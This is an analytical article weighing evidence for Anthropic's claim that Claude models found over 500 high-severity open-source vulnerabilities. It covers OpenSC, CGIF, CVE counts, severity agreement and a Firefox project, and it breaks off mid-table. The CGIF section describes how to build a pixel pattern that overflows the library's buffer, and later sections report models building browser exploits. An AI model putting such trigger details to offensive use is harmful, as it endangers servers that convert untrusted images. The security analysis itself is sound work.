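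OpenSC's history offers some support for Schwartz. In March 2022, the OpenSC developer Frank Morgner (2022) rewrote some code to remove a warning from Coverity, a static analysis tool, and labelled the warning a false positive in the commit message. But an earlier commit, *fixed potential string overflow*, replaced strcat with strlcat for security reasons in a tool where the text came from an option that the user typed.

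The explanation in pull request 3554 is therefore weak evidence either way. Its author was clearly tired of warnings about strcat, but that does not mean this one was wrong, and the explanation does not rule out an overflow.

Changing working code to satisfy a tool can be risky. According to a message on the Python mailing list, a PHP developer replaced strcat with strlcat because Coverity had flagged the code. The developer gave the size of the block as one byte, which left strlcat no room to add anything, and the change created a security hole in PHP 5.3.7.

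Anthropic's case for the OpenSC flaw rests mostly on its general method, in which security researchers validated each flaw before reporting it. Carlini and colleagues mention a crash file for Ghostscript and a proof of concept for CGIF, but for OpenSC they write only that Claude identified the overflow. If Claude did trigger it, Anthropic and reverseics could both be partly right, because the overflow might happen only in a fuzzing test program, like some of the hunt's false positives. Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic's reviewers ruled this out.

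### A CVE for another OpenSC flaw

OpenSC received a CVE entry, CVE-2026-40510, in May 2026. MITRE's public record of the entry (2026) credits "Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic" with finding the flaw. It is in the code for PIV cards, which US government employees use as identity cards. A PIV card's record of old keys can include a web address. If the address is longer than 118 bytes, OpenSC writes past the end of a buffer.

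There is little reason to think CVE-2026-40510 is the strcat flaw from Anthropic's post. Several people matched the code in the post to commit 9ab1daf, and Schwartz connected that commit to pull request 3554. The fix for CVE-2026-40510 is commit 3f24f0b, from pull request 3558. The flaws are in the same project and their pull requests are only four numbers apart, so both may well come from the same search, but it is safer to treat them as two flaws until somebody shows they are the same.

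The entry still helps in judging severity because it shows how others rated a similar discovery by the same team. An attacker has to be physically present and plug in a specially prepared card or USB device. MITRE's record gives the flaw low scores of 1.0 under CVSS 4.0 and 3.8 under CVSS 3.1. Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-40510* (2026) gives it 6.8, just below the high range. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-40510*, the flaw can corrupt memory and may make the system unstable. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation by 1 June, although CVEfeed's *CVE-2026-40510* lists one public proof of concept.

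Other OpenSC flaws have had similar ratings. Debian's *CVE-2025-66215* describes a possible write outside a buffer as a "Minor issue" that did not need its own security update. Anthropic later found another overflow, in the code that handles a card's replies, and its *ANT-2026-2BX2DMM1 · opensc* rates it medium.

The strcat fix probably reached users in the 0.27 series. Malcolm found that the newest release on 20 February, 0.26.1, did not include it. OSV's *CVE-2026-40510* (2026) shows that the fix for the PIV flaw arrived in 0.27.0-rc1, a test version of the next release, and the strcat change was in the source code by then or soon after. Perale's *package/opensc* (2026), which added version 0.27.1 to Buildroot, a toolkit for making small Linux systems, lists security fixes for five CVEs, none of which clearly matches the strcat change. It also omits CVE-2026-40510, which had no public entry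 until 17 days later, so the strcat flaw's absence from the list does not prove that the maintainers thought it was harmless.

The OpenSC code was fragile, and the maintainers were right to replace it. Anthropic may be right that it could overflow, but the evidence doesn't show that an attacker could trigger the overflow in practice. If the attack needs a malicious smart card, as with the PIV flaw, its severity would more likely be rated low or medium than high. The Ghostscript flaw is much better evidence that Claude could find a vulnerability that attackers might use.

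## How did Claude find the CGIF flaw that fuzzers could miss?

Programs use the CGIF library to create GIF images. Before compressing an image, CGIF set aside a block of memory for the result, using a formula for the most space the image could need. Claude read the code and noticed that the formula's estimate was slightly too low. Carlini and colleagues wrote that how Claude then proved this surprised them, because the proof required understanding how GIF compression works.

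### How GIF compression works

A GIF has a palette of up to 256 colours, and each pixel is stored as a number that identifies one of them. GIF compresses these numbers with a method called LZW (Lempel-Ziv-Welch). The encoder, the program that writes the file, builds a table of colour sequences as it goes through the image and gives each sequence a number, called a code. When a sequence comes up again, the encoder writes its code instead of repeating the whole sequence.

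Take an image with four colours, numbered 0 to 3. The table starts with those four entries, as GIFLIB's *What's In A GIF* explains. Code 4 is the "clear" code, which empties the table, and code 5 marks the end of the image. New sequences therefore start at 6. At each step, the encoder finds the longest sequence of upcoming pixels that is already in the table and writes its code. It then adds a new entry, made of that sequence plus the next pixel. For a row of six pixels that all have colour 1, this happens:

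| Pixels covered | Code written | New table entry |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 6 = "1, 1" |
| Second and third | 6 | 7 = "1, 1, 1" |
| Fourth to sixth | 7 | None, because the image ends |

Three codes cover six pixels. The row 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 3 would need six codes, because no pair of neighbouring colours appears twice.

As the table grows, the codes need more bits. In an image with 256 colours they start at 9 bits and can grow to 12, the most GIF allows. Twelve bits can represent 4,096 numbers, so the table can't have more than 4,096 entries. When the table is full, the encoder can keep using it without adding to it, according to the *Cover Sheet for the GIF89a Specification*, or it can write a clear code and start a new table, as CGIF does.

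### The missing clear codes

CGIF's formula left room for one clear code at the start, one code for each pixel and one end code. It left no room for the clear codes that CGIF writes each time the table fills up. Anthropic gives the correct worst case on its dashboard page for the flaw. The difference is one term:

```
CGIF's formula:   1 + pixels + 1
Correct formula:  1 + pixels + resets + 1
```

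The mistake is harmless for most images because compression saves far more codes than the resets add. The buffer overflows only if resets outnumber saved codes.

Suppose an image has 256 colours and 100,000 pixels, and never repeats a pair of neighbouring colours while the table is filling. The colours and the two special codes take up 258 entries, which leaves 3,838 for new sequences. Each code covers one pixel and adds one entry, so CGIF has to clear the table about every 3,838 pixels, or 26 times. It writes 100,028 codes into a buffer with room for 100,002. If each code takes two bytes, the last 26 codes overwrite 52 bytes of whatever comes next in memory.

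This example assumes that CGIF clears the table only when it is completely full. Almost all GIF encoders do this, according to *flexiGIF*, the web page of a tool for making GIFs smaller, but a few clear the table at 4,093 entries. The example would still have 26 resets if CGIF did the same.

The flaw was in how CGIF counted the codes. Carlini and colleagues explained it more loosely, writing that CGIF assumed compressed data would always be smaller than the original. But a GIF that doesn't compress is larger than its pixels even without the clear codes, since each 8-bit pixel gets a code of 9 to 12 bits. The image in the example would grow by about 40%, almost none of it because of the clear codes. A mistake about file size would therefore have been much easier to trigger than the actual flaw.

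### Why random pixels don't trigger it

A fuzzer that generates random images is unlikely to find this flaw. Random data compresses badly, but even random pixels repeat too often to trigger it.

With 256 colours, there are 65,536 possible pairs of neighbouring pixels, and the table contains nearly 3,838 of them when it is full. By then, the encoder will have met a pair already in the table about 110 times in a random image, saving one code each time, while the reset adds only one code. The chance of filling the table without a repeat is far below one in a trillion trillion. A larger image doesn't help, because the number of codes saved grows with the number of resets.

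Images with few colours can't trigger the flaw. With 63 colours, for example, there are only 3,969 possible pairs, but the table has room for 4,030 new entries. Filling it therefore requires some longer sequences, which means the encoder uses fewer codes.

However, the flaw is easy to trigger on purpose. One suitable pattern is 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 3 and so on up to 0, 255, followed by 1, 2, 1, 3 and so on up to 1, 255, then the same for each later colour. It runs for 65,280 pixels without repeating a pair, and a few lines of Python can produce it. Anthropic has not published Claude's input, which may have looked quite different. But anyone building such an input has to know what the table does with repeated sequences, and that understanding impressed Carlini and colleagues.

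### What code coverage doesn't measure

Programmers often judge their tests by coverage. Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests have run, and branch coverage is the share of its decisions, such as "if the table is full", that have gone each possible way. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that tests could reach 100% line and branch coverage and still miss the CGIF flaw.

The faulty formula runs for every image. A large, detailed photograph also fills the table and triggers the code that clears it. A test with that photograph and a few simpler images could cover every line and branch involved without causing an overflow. The overflow depends on how many pairs repeat over thousands of pixels, which coverage does not record.

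This is also a problem for coverage-guided fuzzers, which build on inputs that reach new code. Once such a fuzzer has an image that fills the table, it has reached all the relevant code. An image with 100 repeated pairs runs the same lines as an image with only one, so coverage doesn't show that the second is much closer to an overflow. Many fuzzers also keep a rough count of how often each branch runs, but the count is unlikely to show such a small difference.

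Fuzzers had a chance to find the flaw. A copy of CGIF's project page at Ecosyste.ms shows that its "Fuzzing Status" badge already linked to OSS-Fuzz in May 2025, seven months before Claude's discovery. Anthropic gave no figures for how thoroughly OSS-Fuzz had tested CGIF. If the test program mostly made tiny images, the fuzzers would have missed the flaw for a simpler reason, since an image needs more than about 3,800 pixels, or roughly 62 by 62, to fill the table even once.

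A reviewer who knew LZW could also have found the flaw by checking the formula and counting the codes, and a programmer could have added a test that compares the number of codes with the size of the buffer. But someone would first have had to suspect that this formula was wrong, and Claude did so without a hint.

### Did Claude trigger the flaw?

Anthropic's two accounts disagree on whether Claude produced a proof of concept. Carlini and colleagues wrote in February that it had, but the dashboard page Anthropic published in July lists the discovery method as "static analysis — not yet dynamically reproduced". That would mean Claude had found the flaw by reading the code and nobody had yet triggered it. The page includes no test input, and its fields for reproduction steps and a proof of concept are empty.

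The July wording, "not yet reproduced", was probably stock text. It also appears on Anthropic's *ANT-2026-WG9N02WM · libjxl* (2026) and *ANT-2026-3CJT2BP4 · libjxl* (2026), which describe two flaws in a library for JPEG XL images. Trail of Bits reviewed both flaws and confirmed they were real. Anthropic says its outside firms reproduce each flaw they review, so the phrase was most likely out of date on those pages. Anthropic seems to use it whenever a record has no test file attached.

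The empty fields don't settle the matter either, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company leaves a field empty if the information was unknown or if it chose to leave it out of the sealed record.

Anthropic created the CGIF record and the two libjxl records within 26 seconds of one another on 29 March 2026. It was probably copying a batch of older findings into a new system, and the missing file may have been left out then.

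The title of the CGIF record fits the February account better. It looks like a folder name containing the project, the test program "cgif_fuzzer" and a timestamp of 02:08 on 18 December 2025. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-YMN2QG55 · libjxl* describes running a similarly named test program, "djxl_fuzzer", on an input file, so the CGIF folder may have held the results of a run that produced a crash.

Anthropic has not explained the mismatch, so this remains a guess, but the case for the CGIF flaw doesn't depend on it. Anyone can count the codes and see that the old formula gave too low a result, and the maintainer changed the code on the day the report arrived. The evidence is much stronger than for the OpenSC flaw.

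### From discovery to fix

Anthropic reported the flaw on 19 January 2026, 32 days after Claude found it, and the maintainer fixed it that day. Malcolm found the fix in CGIF version 0.5.1. CGIF was the only one of the three projects in Anthropic's post that had released its fix by 20 February.

Anthropic's page gives 8 May as the date the maintainer acknowledged the report, more than three months after fixing the flaw. Anthropic sealed the record on the same day, so the date probably reflects its own record-keeping. It published the page on the evening of 20 July, Pacific Time, which was 21 July in UTC, the time zone its dashboard now uses.

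The flaw seems never to have received a CVE. Malcolm could not find one in February, and Anthropic listed none for CGIF on its November dashboard. The "advisory" link on the page for the flaw leads to the pull request with the fix. Organizations that rely on CVE entries to decide what to update may therefore have had no warning about the flaw.

CGIF does have a CVE for another flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-4985* (2026) describes a mistake in how the library handles an image's width and height, with a medium severity score of 5.3. It affects versions up to 0.5.2, including 0.5.1, which fixed the flaw Claude found.

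### Who controls the pixels?

Claude rated the flaw high-severity, but Anthropic's page shows no rating from an outside firm or the maintainer.

CGIF creates GIFs, so an attacker can exploit the flaw only through a program that uses CGIF to save image data from untrusted users. Anthropic gives the example of an image-processing system that converts images to GIF, as a website might do with its users' uploads. An attacker can't exploit the flaw in a program that only makes GIFs of its own charts. Many other dangerous image flaws are in decoders, the programs that open image files, and an attacker can exploit those by getting somebody to open a malicious file.

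The pixels also have to reach CGIF almost unchanged. In the example with 100,000 pixels, 26 repeated pairs would save enough codes to prevent the overflow. Resizing an upload or first saving it as a JPEG will probably ruin the pattern. CGIF itself can also reduce a full-colour image to 256 colours, which may merge similar colours and create repeats. Reordering the palette makes no difference, because LZW depends only on which pixels match. The most exposed websites would be those that save an uploaded GIF or PNG as a new GIF without changing its pixels.

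An attacker would have some control over the damage on such a site. In the example, the overflow would consist of the colours of the last 25 pixels and the end code. An image with 10 million pixels could make CGIF write about 2,600 codes past the end of the buffer. That could easily crash the program, but whether the attacker could take it over would depend on what was next to the buffer in memory. "High" is a reasonable rating for a server that converts strangers' images without altering them. The risk was probably much lower for most other programs that use CGIF.

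## Does public evidence support the figure of 500?

When Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities, they claimed that the flaws were real, new to the maintainers and serious, and that there were more than 500 of them. Most of the flaws are probably real, and most were probably new. Fewer may deserve the label "high-severity", and nobody outside Anthropic can count them.

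### The doubts in February

In Goodin's thread on Mastodon, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had given no CVE numbers or links to fixes, even for the three flaws it described. Other users worked out which code changes probably fixed the Ghostscript and OpenSC flaws, but only because Anthropic's post named those projects. Anthropic did not name the projects affected by the flaws beyond those three. Two weeks after the announcement, Malcolm found that none of the three flaws seemed to have a CVE. He wondered whether the others also lacked CVEs, and whether this meant the maintainers did not think the findings were important.

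A user called mweiss asked how many flaws Claude had reported in order to get 500 real ones. Another user, leberschnitzel, also wanted to know, despite having defended Anthropic's account of the Ghostscript flaw. Anthropic has never published that number for the February search.

Some of the other objections were weaker. One user found the round number suspicious, but "more than 500" is a normal way to report a total of, say, 512. Another asked whether the projects were popular or abandoned, but most of the flaws came from the widely used projects in OSS-Fuzz.

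Schneier (2026), in *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster*, called the news "amazing", but several readers of his blog disagreed. One pointed out that Anthropic had described only three flaws. Another wrote that Ghostscript is so old and messy that any tool would find something in it, and wanted to see Claude beat ordinary code scanners in a controlled test. Finding 500 flaws is less impressive but more plausible if old C programs contain many undiscovered ones.

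Willison (2026) reposted a defence of the work by Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher who thought it was silly to suspect fraud. Ptacek argued that the task suits language models, and that AI companies have no need to fake results because they have enormous amounts of money and can pay for real vulnerability research. This is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic invented the flaws, but it doesn't rule out that the company counted real flaws generously, for example by rating medium ones as high.

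### Are the flaws real?

Anthropic's sanitizer check and human review, which according to Axios covered every flaw, should have removed most false findings. The three public examples are too few to test whether they did. The Ghostscript and CGIF flaws were almost certainly real, but outsiders still have reason to doubt the one in OpenSC.

The flaws that Claude models have found since provide much more evidence. By 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic's dashboard, the models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. If the error rate was the same in February, reviewers rejected about 30 candidates for every 500 they confirmed. That would be a reassuring answer to mweiss, but it is only a guess, because many of the later candidates came from stronger models.

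The 94.2% also needs some care because Anthropic chose and engaged the firms, and it accepts that they may sometimes get a finding wrong. The firms do have reputations to protect, since they write the reports that go to maintainers. A bigger problem is that the 6,376 findings are not a random sample. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they sent the most severe bugs to human reviewers first. The rate therefore can't show how many of the other 31,590 candidates are real.

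Anthropic counts a bug as "confirmed" even if somebody had already reported it or if it is a "won't fix" finding, meaning a real bug that the maintainer is unlikely to repair. Anthropic says the number of patches is a more reliable measure of impact, although a slow one.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has checked Anthropic's figures in several articles. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) questions the confirmation rate, then 91.4%, and examines the ledger, Anthropic's public list of findings it has reported or plans to report. In September, the ledger contained 245 withdrawn findings and 202 fixed ones.

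Withdrawals made up 9% of the 2,736 findings on the ledger at the time. Comparing them with fixes makes the record look worse than it is, because fixes take a long time. Anthropic also withdraws an entry when somebody edits its details, which changes its hash, or when the flaw was already known. The share of findings withdrawn because they were wrong is therefore at most 9%, and lower if any were withdrawn for these other reasons.

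Garrity's other, more troubling example involves Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, who received five findings from Mythos Preview. Only one was a vulnerability, while three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. Five findings are far too few to overturn a rate based on thousands, but Stenberg knows curl's code better than an outside reviewer could.

The best evidence for Opus 4.6 itself comes from Firefox. Carlini and colleagues reported that all 112 bugs they submitted were real, and credited AddressSanitizer for this. The February hunt also used AddressSanitizer, so it seems likely that well over 90% of the 500 were real bugs.

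### Did the maintainers already know about them?

Claude worked on the latest source code, so it would not have found flaws that the maintainers had already fixed. The main risk was that somebody else had already reported a flaw that the maintainers had not yet fixed. Outsiders often can't check this because maintainers usually keep such reports private.

Among the later findings, Garrity found 18 flaws on the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If all 18 were among the 202 that the ledger then listed as fixed, that would be about one in eleven. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* mentions an OpenSSL flaw that the company AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Some of the other cases may just be dating errors, since Anthropic added many older findings to its records after the fact.

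A flaw can also be unknown when Claude finds it but known by the time Anthropic sends the report. Garrity expects this to happen more often as findings wait for review and other people search the same code, many of them with AI tools. On 5 February, Anthropic had only "begun reporting" the 500, so some may have stopped being zero-days before Anthropic reported them, though they would still have been new discoveries when Claude found them.

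In March, Ben Asher and colleagues called all 500 "zero-day vulnerabilities" but gave no evidence that anyone had checked each one with its maintainer. The description is probably true of most of them but unlikely to be true of all.

### Are they high-severity?

Anthropic gave no severity scores in February, and its later descriptions were inconsistent. On 20 February, it wrote that its team had found "over 500 vulnerabilities", dropping the term "high-severity". It also said it was still working through triage, which means sorting reports and deciding how serious each one is. This leaves it unclear whether people had already agreed on the severity of all 500 or many of the ratings were Claude's, though Anthropic may only have meant that maintainers were assessing the reports.

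Claude's later ratings look accurate at first. On its November dashboard, Anthropic compares them with those of the outside firms for 1,868 findings:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 302 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 1,128 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 404 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 34 |

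Claude rated 1,430 of these findings high or critical, and the firms agreed that 1,373 of them (96%) were one or the other. Claude was less reliable at distinguishing critical findings from high ones. The firms confirmed only 170 of its 302 critical ratings, though they lowered most of the others just to high. They also raised 38 findings from medium or low to high or critical.

If that 96% applied to the February flaws, about 480 of the 500 would be high-severity. However, the table covers only findings that the firms reviewed and that Anthropic put on its ledger because it had reported them or planned to. Anthropic says it prioritizes reporting critical and high-severity flaws, so if a firm lowers a finding from high to medium, Anthropic may leave it in the queue, and the disagreement would not appear in the table. The firms may also see Claude's rating before they give their own, which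 would make agreement more likely.

An earlier set of figures avoids part of this problem because it gives results for everything the reviewers had assessed. The figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May progress report on the company's programme for securing important software with Mythos Preview. By then, reviewers had assessed 1,752 open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and of high or critical severity.

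The flaws announced in February had already been screened for false positives, so the fairest comparison leaves false positives out of the May data too. Of the 1,587 real flaws in May, 69% were of high or critical severity. At that rate, about 345 of the 500 flaws would be high or critical.

The selection of findings for the ledger probably explains much of the difference between 69% in May and 96% in November, so the May figure is the better guide. Claude's ratings may also have improved over that time, and Anthropic may have changed how it asks for them, but 27 percentage points would be a very large improvement.

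In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported much closer agreement. Their expert contractors gave the same rating as Claude in 89% of 198 reports and were within one level in 98%. The larger May sample is harder to reconcile with these figures than the November table is. The early reports may have been unusually clear cases, or different reviewers may have used different standards.

Maintainers rate severity even more strictly. In September, Garrity looked at the findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers therefore agreed with at most 56% (51.3 / 91.5) of Claude's high and critical ratings. For 500 flaws, that would be at most about 280.

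Anthropic says this is because projects often have their own severity rules, which Claude doesn't see when it rates a flaw. For example, a project may treat a crash as minor if the program restarts by itself. Maintainers usually know more about how people use the software, but they may also have reasons to play down a flaw. Their ratings come mostly from published advisories, which leave out any flaw that hasn't been fixed yet.

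Garrity also criticized Anthropic for publishing the ratings without the CVSS metrics behind them, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network and whether the victim has to open a file. Without these metrics, outsiders can't see why Claude and a maintainer disagreed, or even tell whether everyone used the same scale.

Carlini and colleagues also ran Opus 4.6 once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into OSS-Fuzz projects. They graded the worst crash it could produce on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times and tier 3 once.

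These tiers measure what the model did, and a skilled attacker might turn a tier 1 crash into something worse. Still, the February flaws came mostly from the same collection of software. If their proofs of concept were similar, Anthropic or its reviewers must usually have rated a flaw high-severity based on what an attacker might be able to do with it, because Claude had not shown that anyone could take control.

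None of these rates comes from the February flaws. If human reviewers set the severity of all 500 and left out everything below high, the share that was truly high-severity could be close to 100%. But two of the three flaws that Anthropic chose to show the public don't clearly qualify as high-severity. More likely, a few hundred of the 500 were high-severity and many of the rest were medium.

### Are there more than 500?

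CVE records are one place to look for public evidence of the 500 vulnerabilities. In April 2026, Garrity searched the whole CVE database for the word "Anthropic" and reported on VulnCheck's blog that it appeared in 75 records. Of these, 35 were about flaws in Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code, or in other companies' software that connects to them. The other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or people working with them.

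| Product | CVE records crediting Anthropic or its partners, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Firefox | 28 |
| wolfSSL | 9 |
| NGINX Plus | 1 |
| FreeBSD | 1 |
| OpenSSL | 1 |

None of the 40 was in Ghostscript, OpenSC or CGIF. The Firefox flaws came from a project with Mozilla that Ben Asher and colleagues describe separately from the 500. Of the other twelve, Anthropic credits Mythos Preview with the FreeBSD flaw and at least one of those in wolfSSL, an encryption library. So probably at most ten of the records Garrity found belong to the February 500, and perhaps none do.

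Anthropic may have found more than the ten flaws Garrity counted. He published the count 69 days after the announcement, so the usual 90-day disclosure period had not ended for flaws that Anthropic reported on or after the day of the announcement. Maintainers may also fix a flaw without asking for a CVE, as seems to have happened with CGIF. The organization that issues a CVE decides how to fill in the credits. Some records name Carlini, some name a team "using Claude", and others name Calif, an outside security firm that worked with Anthropic. A record with no credit would not have appeared in Garrity's search.

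The number of CVEs has since grown, as one would expect if delay caused much of the gap. In July, Garrity counted 126 published CVEs from Anthropic's programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. On its November dashboard, Anthropic reported 230 CVEs, not all of them public, and 503 GitHub Security Advisories, which are notices that projects publish on the code-sharing site. A flaw can have both. These totals aren't directly comparable with Garrity's first count, and they include many flaws that Claude models found after February.

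Anthropic's own list of public CVEs is also incomplete. It omits the three February flaws and CVE-2026-40510, the OpenSC flaw that MITRE's record credits to Carlini. The dashboard therefore doesn't cover everything Anthropic's researchers have found, and some of the February flaws may never have been on it.

Duplicates could make the true number smaller. Claude removed many before the human review, and the researchers who wrote the patches would have noticed others. But some could have been missed, because two crashes in different places can have the same cause. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its dashboard totals, partly because many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of its other findings.

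A total of 500 different flaws is still believable. In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, Opus 4.6 caused at least 250 crashes at the two lowest tiers with a single run on each entry point. Some of these probably shared a cause, and others may not have been vulnerabilities, but 20 runs would find many that one run missed.

Claude models together have also passed 500 by now. The outside firms have rated more than 1,400 of the models' findings high or critical, and by November maintainers had patched 629 flaws of all severities that Anthropic had reported. These totals make the February claim easier to believe but can't confirm it, because a stronger model may have found most of these flaws later.

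In May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, but this does not confirm the figure of 500. Anthropic attributed the 530 to Mythos Preview, both when it gave the estimate and in the first version of the dashboard, which it launched the same day. For 175 of them, the severity was the model's own estimate. The 530 are therefore a separate count, although the two may overlap if Anthropic attributed some older flaws to the wrong model, as it seems to have done for CGIF.

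No later list shows which flaws were among the original 500. Anthropic names a model on the page for each flaw it has made public, including its *ANT-2026-T44WA684 · ImageMagick* (2026), which three assessors all rated high. But the CGIF page shows that these model labels may be unreliable, and the ledger omits even the project's name until the disclosure period ends.

Counting the entries dated before 5 February would not work either, because Anthropic can enter a flaw in its tracker weeks after finding it. Anthropic reported the flaw in *ANT-2026-GSDN3H7W · opensc* (2026) to the maintainer on 3 March but entered it in the tracker only on 29 March, at least 26 days after discovery. The sealed record has no discovery date. Garrity also found that the dashboard's totals did not match the entries on the ledger, perhaps partly because Anthropic keeps some details private until a disclosure period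 ends.

Anthropic could have let others check the number without revealing any flaws. It began publishing hashes of unfixed vulnerabilities in April. If it had done the same for all 500 on 5 February, anyone could now match each published flaw to a hash from that day and see how many of the original findings turned out to be real, new and serious.

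## What did Opus 4.6 find in Firefox?

In two weeks of searching Firefox's code in early 2026, Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them rated high-severity by Mozilla, which makes the browser. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bug reports, and Mozilla's engineers decided which bugs were vulnerabilities, rated them and published the CVEs. These flaws are separate from the 500 announced in February, but they are the best outside check on what the model could do, because nobody outside Anthropic can go through the 500 one by one.

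### From old flaws to new ones

The project began as a benchmark. According to Ben Asher and colleagues, Opus 4.5 was close to solving every CyberGym task in late 2025, presumably over repeated attempts, since its one-attempt score was 51%. The team wanted a harder test, so they collected old Firefox CVEs and asked Claude to reproduce them in older versions of the browser. Opus 4.6 reproduced a high percentage, though Anthropic did not publish the figure. Claude might have read about these public flaws in training, so the team then asked it to find new ones in the current version.

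Firefox is a hard target because Mozilla and outside researchers have fuzzed and reviewed it for decades. It is also an important one because hundreds of millions of people use it to open untrusted web pages.

Claude started with Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from any website a user visits and which researchers can study separately from the rest of the browser. After 20 minutes, Claude reported a use-after-free. In this type of memory corruption, a program frees a block of memory but keeps using it, so an attacker may be able to put other data there.

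Three Anthropic researchers confirmed the flaw, and the team then reported it to Mozilla with a fix that Claude had written. By then, Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the engine. A Mozilla researcher contacted the team and, after some discussion, encouraged them to send everything in bulk, including crashes that might not matter for security. This reporting process was much looser than the one for the 500 open-source vulnerabilities. Anthropic then scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files across the browser.

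### What Mozilla thought of the reports

Mozilla was pleased with the bug reports it received. In *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*, it wrote that AI-assisted reports had often wasted maintainers' time, but that these were different. Each came with a minimal test case, a very small input that triggers the bug, so an engineer could run it and see the problem without having to trust Claude's explanation. Mozilla began fixing the first bugs within hours.

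Mozilla's team told Anthropic that detailed proofs of concept and suggested patches also helped them trust the reports. But Mozilla wrote its own fixes, so Claude's patches were probably most useful for showing what caused each bug.

The other 90 bugs were not vulnerabilities. Some of the less serious findings were assertion failures, which happen when a program reaches a state its developers thought was impossible and a built-in check stops it. Fuzzers often find these too, but Mozilla reported that Claude had also found types of logic errors that fuzzers had missed.

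All 112 bugs were real, as Carlini and colleagues reported, but only about one in five was a vulnerability. Mozilla had asked for the doubtful ones, so the ratio doesn't reflect badly on Anthropic. It also doesn't apply to the 500 open-source vulnerabilities, because human reviewers had already filtered those.

### The 22 vulnerabilities

Mozilla published the flaws on 24 February 2026, ten days before Anthropic announced the project. In its security advisory for Firefox 148, Mozilla (2026) credited seven people "using Claude from Anthropic" with all 22. Grouped by the part of the browser they affected, they were:

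| Part of Firefox | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript engine, including WebAssembly | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Page structure and HTML | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Audio and video | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Storage, images and networking | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Thirteen of the 22 were use-after-free flaws, a form of memory corruption, which Anthropic had also looked for in the February hunt. More than half were outside the JavaScript engine, which suggests that the method did not depend on one unusually weak part of the browser.

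Anthropic said the 14 high-severity flaws equaled almost a fifth of the number Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. It also said, in a chart caption, that the 22 vulnerabilities Claude found were more than the total reported from all sources in any single month of that year. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude AI uncovers over 100 security vulnerabilities in Firefox* gives the total for February 2026 as 52, so Claude accounted for about 42% of them.

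These comparisons may overstate Claude's results. A graph in Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) shows about 20 to 30 security fixes in each month of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's caption. The counts probably differ because Mozilla used to group many of the bugs its own staff found under a single CVE, while each flaw Anthropic found got its own. One CVE from April 2026 covers 154 bugs. Even by Mozilla's higher count, Claude found about as many vulnerabilities in two weeks as Mozilla usually fixed in a month.

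Mozilla has since begun publishing a separate advisory for each memory flaw its staff find. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warned that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security.

Mozilla rates a flaw high if normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it. It lowers the rating to moderate if the victim would have to take unusual and complex steps. Mozilla generally doesn't build an exploit before rating a flaw. If AddressSanitizer reports a dangerous type of memory error, Mozilla assumes that somebody could exploit it with enough effort. This is sensible for a company that wants to fix flaws quickly, but the 14 ratings don't show that 14 attacks were possible.

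### Could Claude attack the browser?

Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 the bugs it had found and asked it to build working exploits. The team ran this test several hundred times from different starting points, at a cost of about $4,000, and the model succeeded twice.

Both exploits worked only in a test environment without some of Firefox's normal protections. The most important missing protection was the sandbox, which isolates the code that displays a website from the rest of the computer. An attacker who takes over that code usually needs at least one more flaw to escape the sandbox. Ben Asher and colleagues accepted that Firefox's other defences would have stopped both attacks.

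None of the 22 flaws Claude found would obviously have helped an attacker escape the sandbox. In the same advisory, Mozilla labelled five flaws as sandbox escapes, all reported by other researchers. But Opus 4.6 could find such flaws, because Mozilla later built its own harness, asked the model to look specifically for sandbox escapes, and found what it called an "impressive amount" of previously unknown vulnerabilities.

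Anthropic concluded that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one. It did not publish the cost of the search, but the two exploits cost about $2,000 each, so finding a flaw would have cost about $200.

### Why the gap mattered, and how quickly it closed

In March, Ben Asher and colleagues argued that Opus 4.6 gave defenders the advantage because it was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Maintainers can fix a known flaw without building an exploit, but attackers need one that works.

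This argument was reasonable for attackers who relied on Claude for everything, but weaker for skilled ones, who could let Claude find a flaw and then write the exploit themselves. The team also expected the gap to close soon, and a month later Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had produced 181 working exploits in the same Firefox test.

By then, Anthropic had turned the test into a benchmark of 250 attempts, five for each of 50 groups of crashes. It has since used the benchmark on newer models, always without the browser's sandbox:

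| Model | Working exploits in 250 attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
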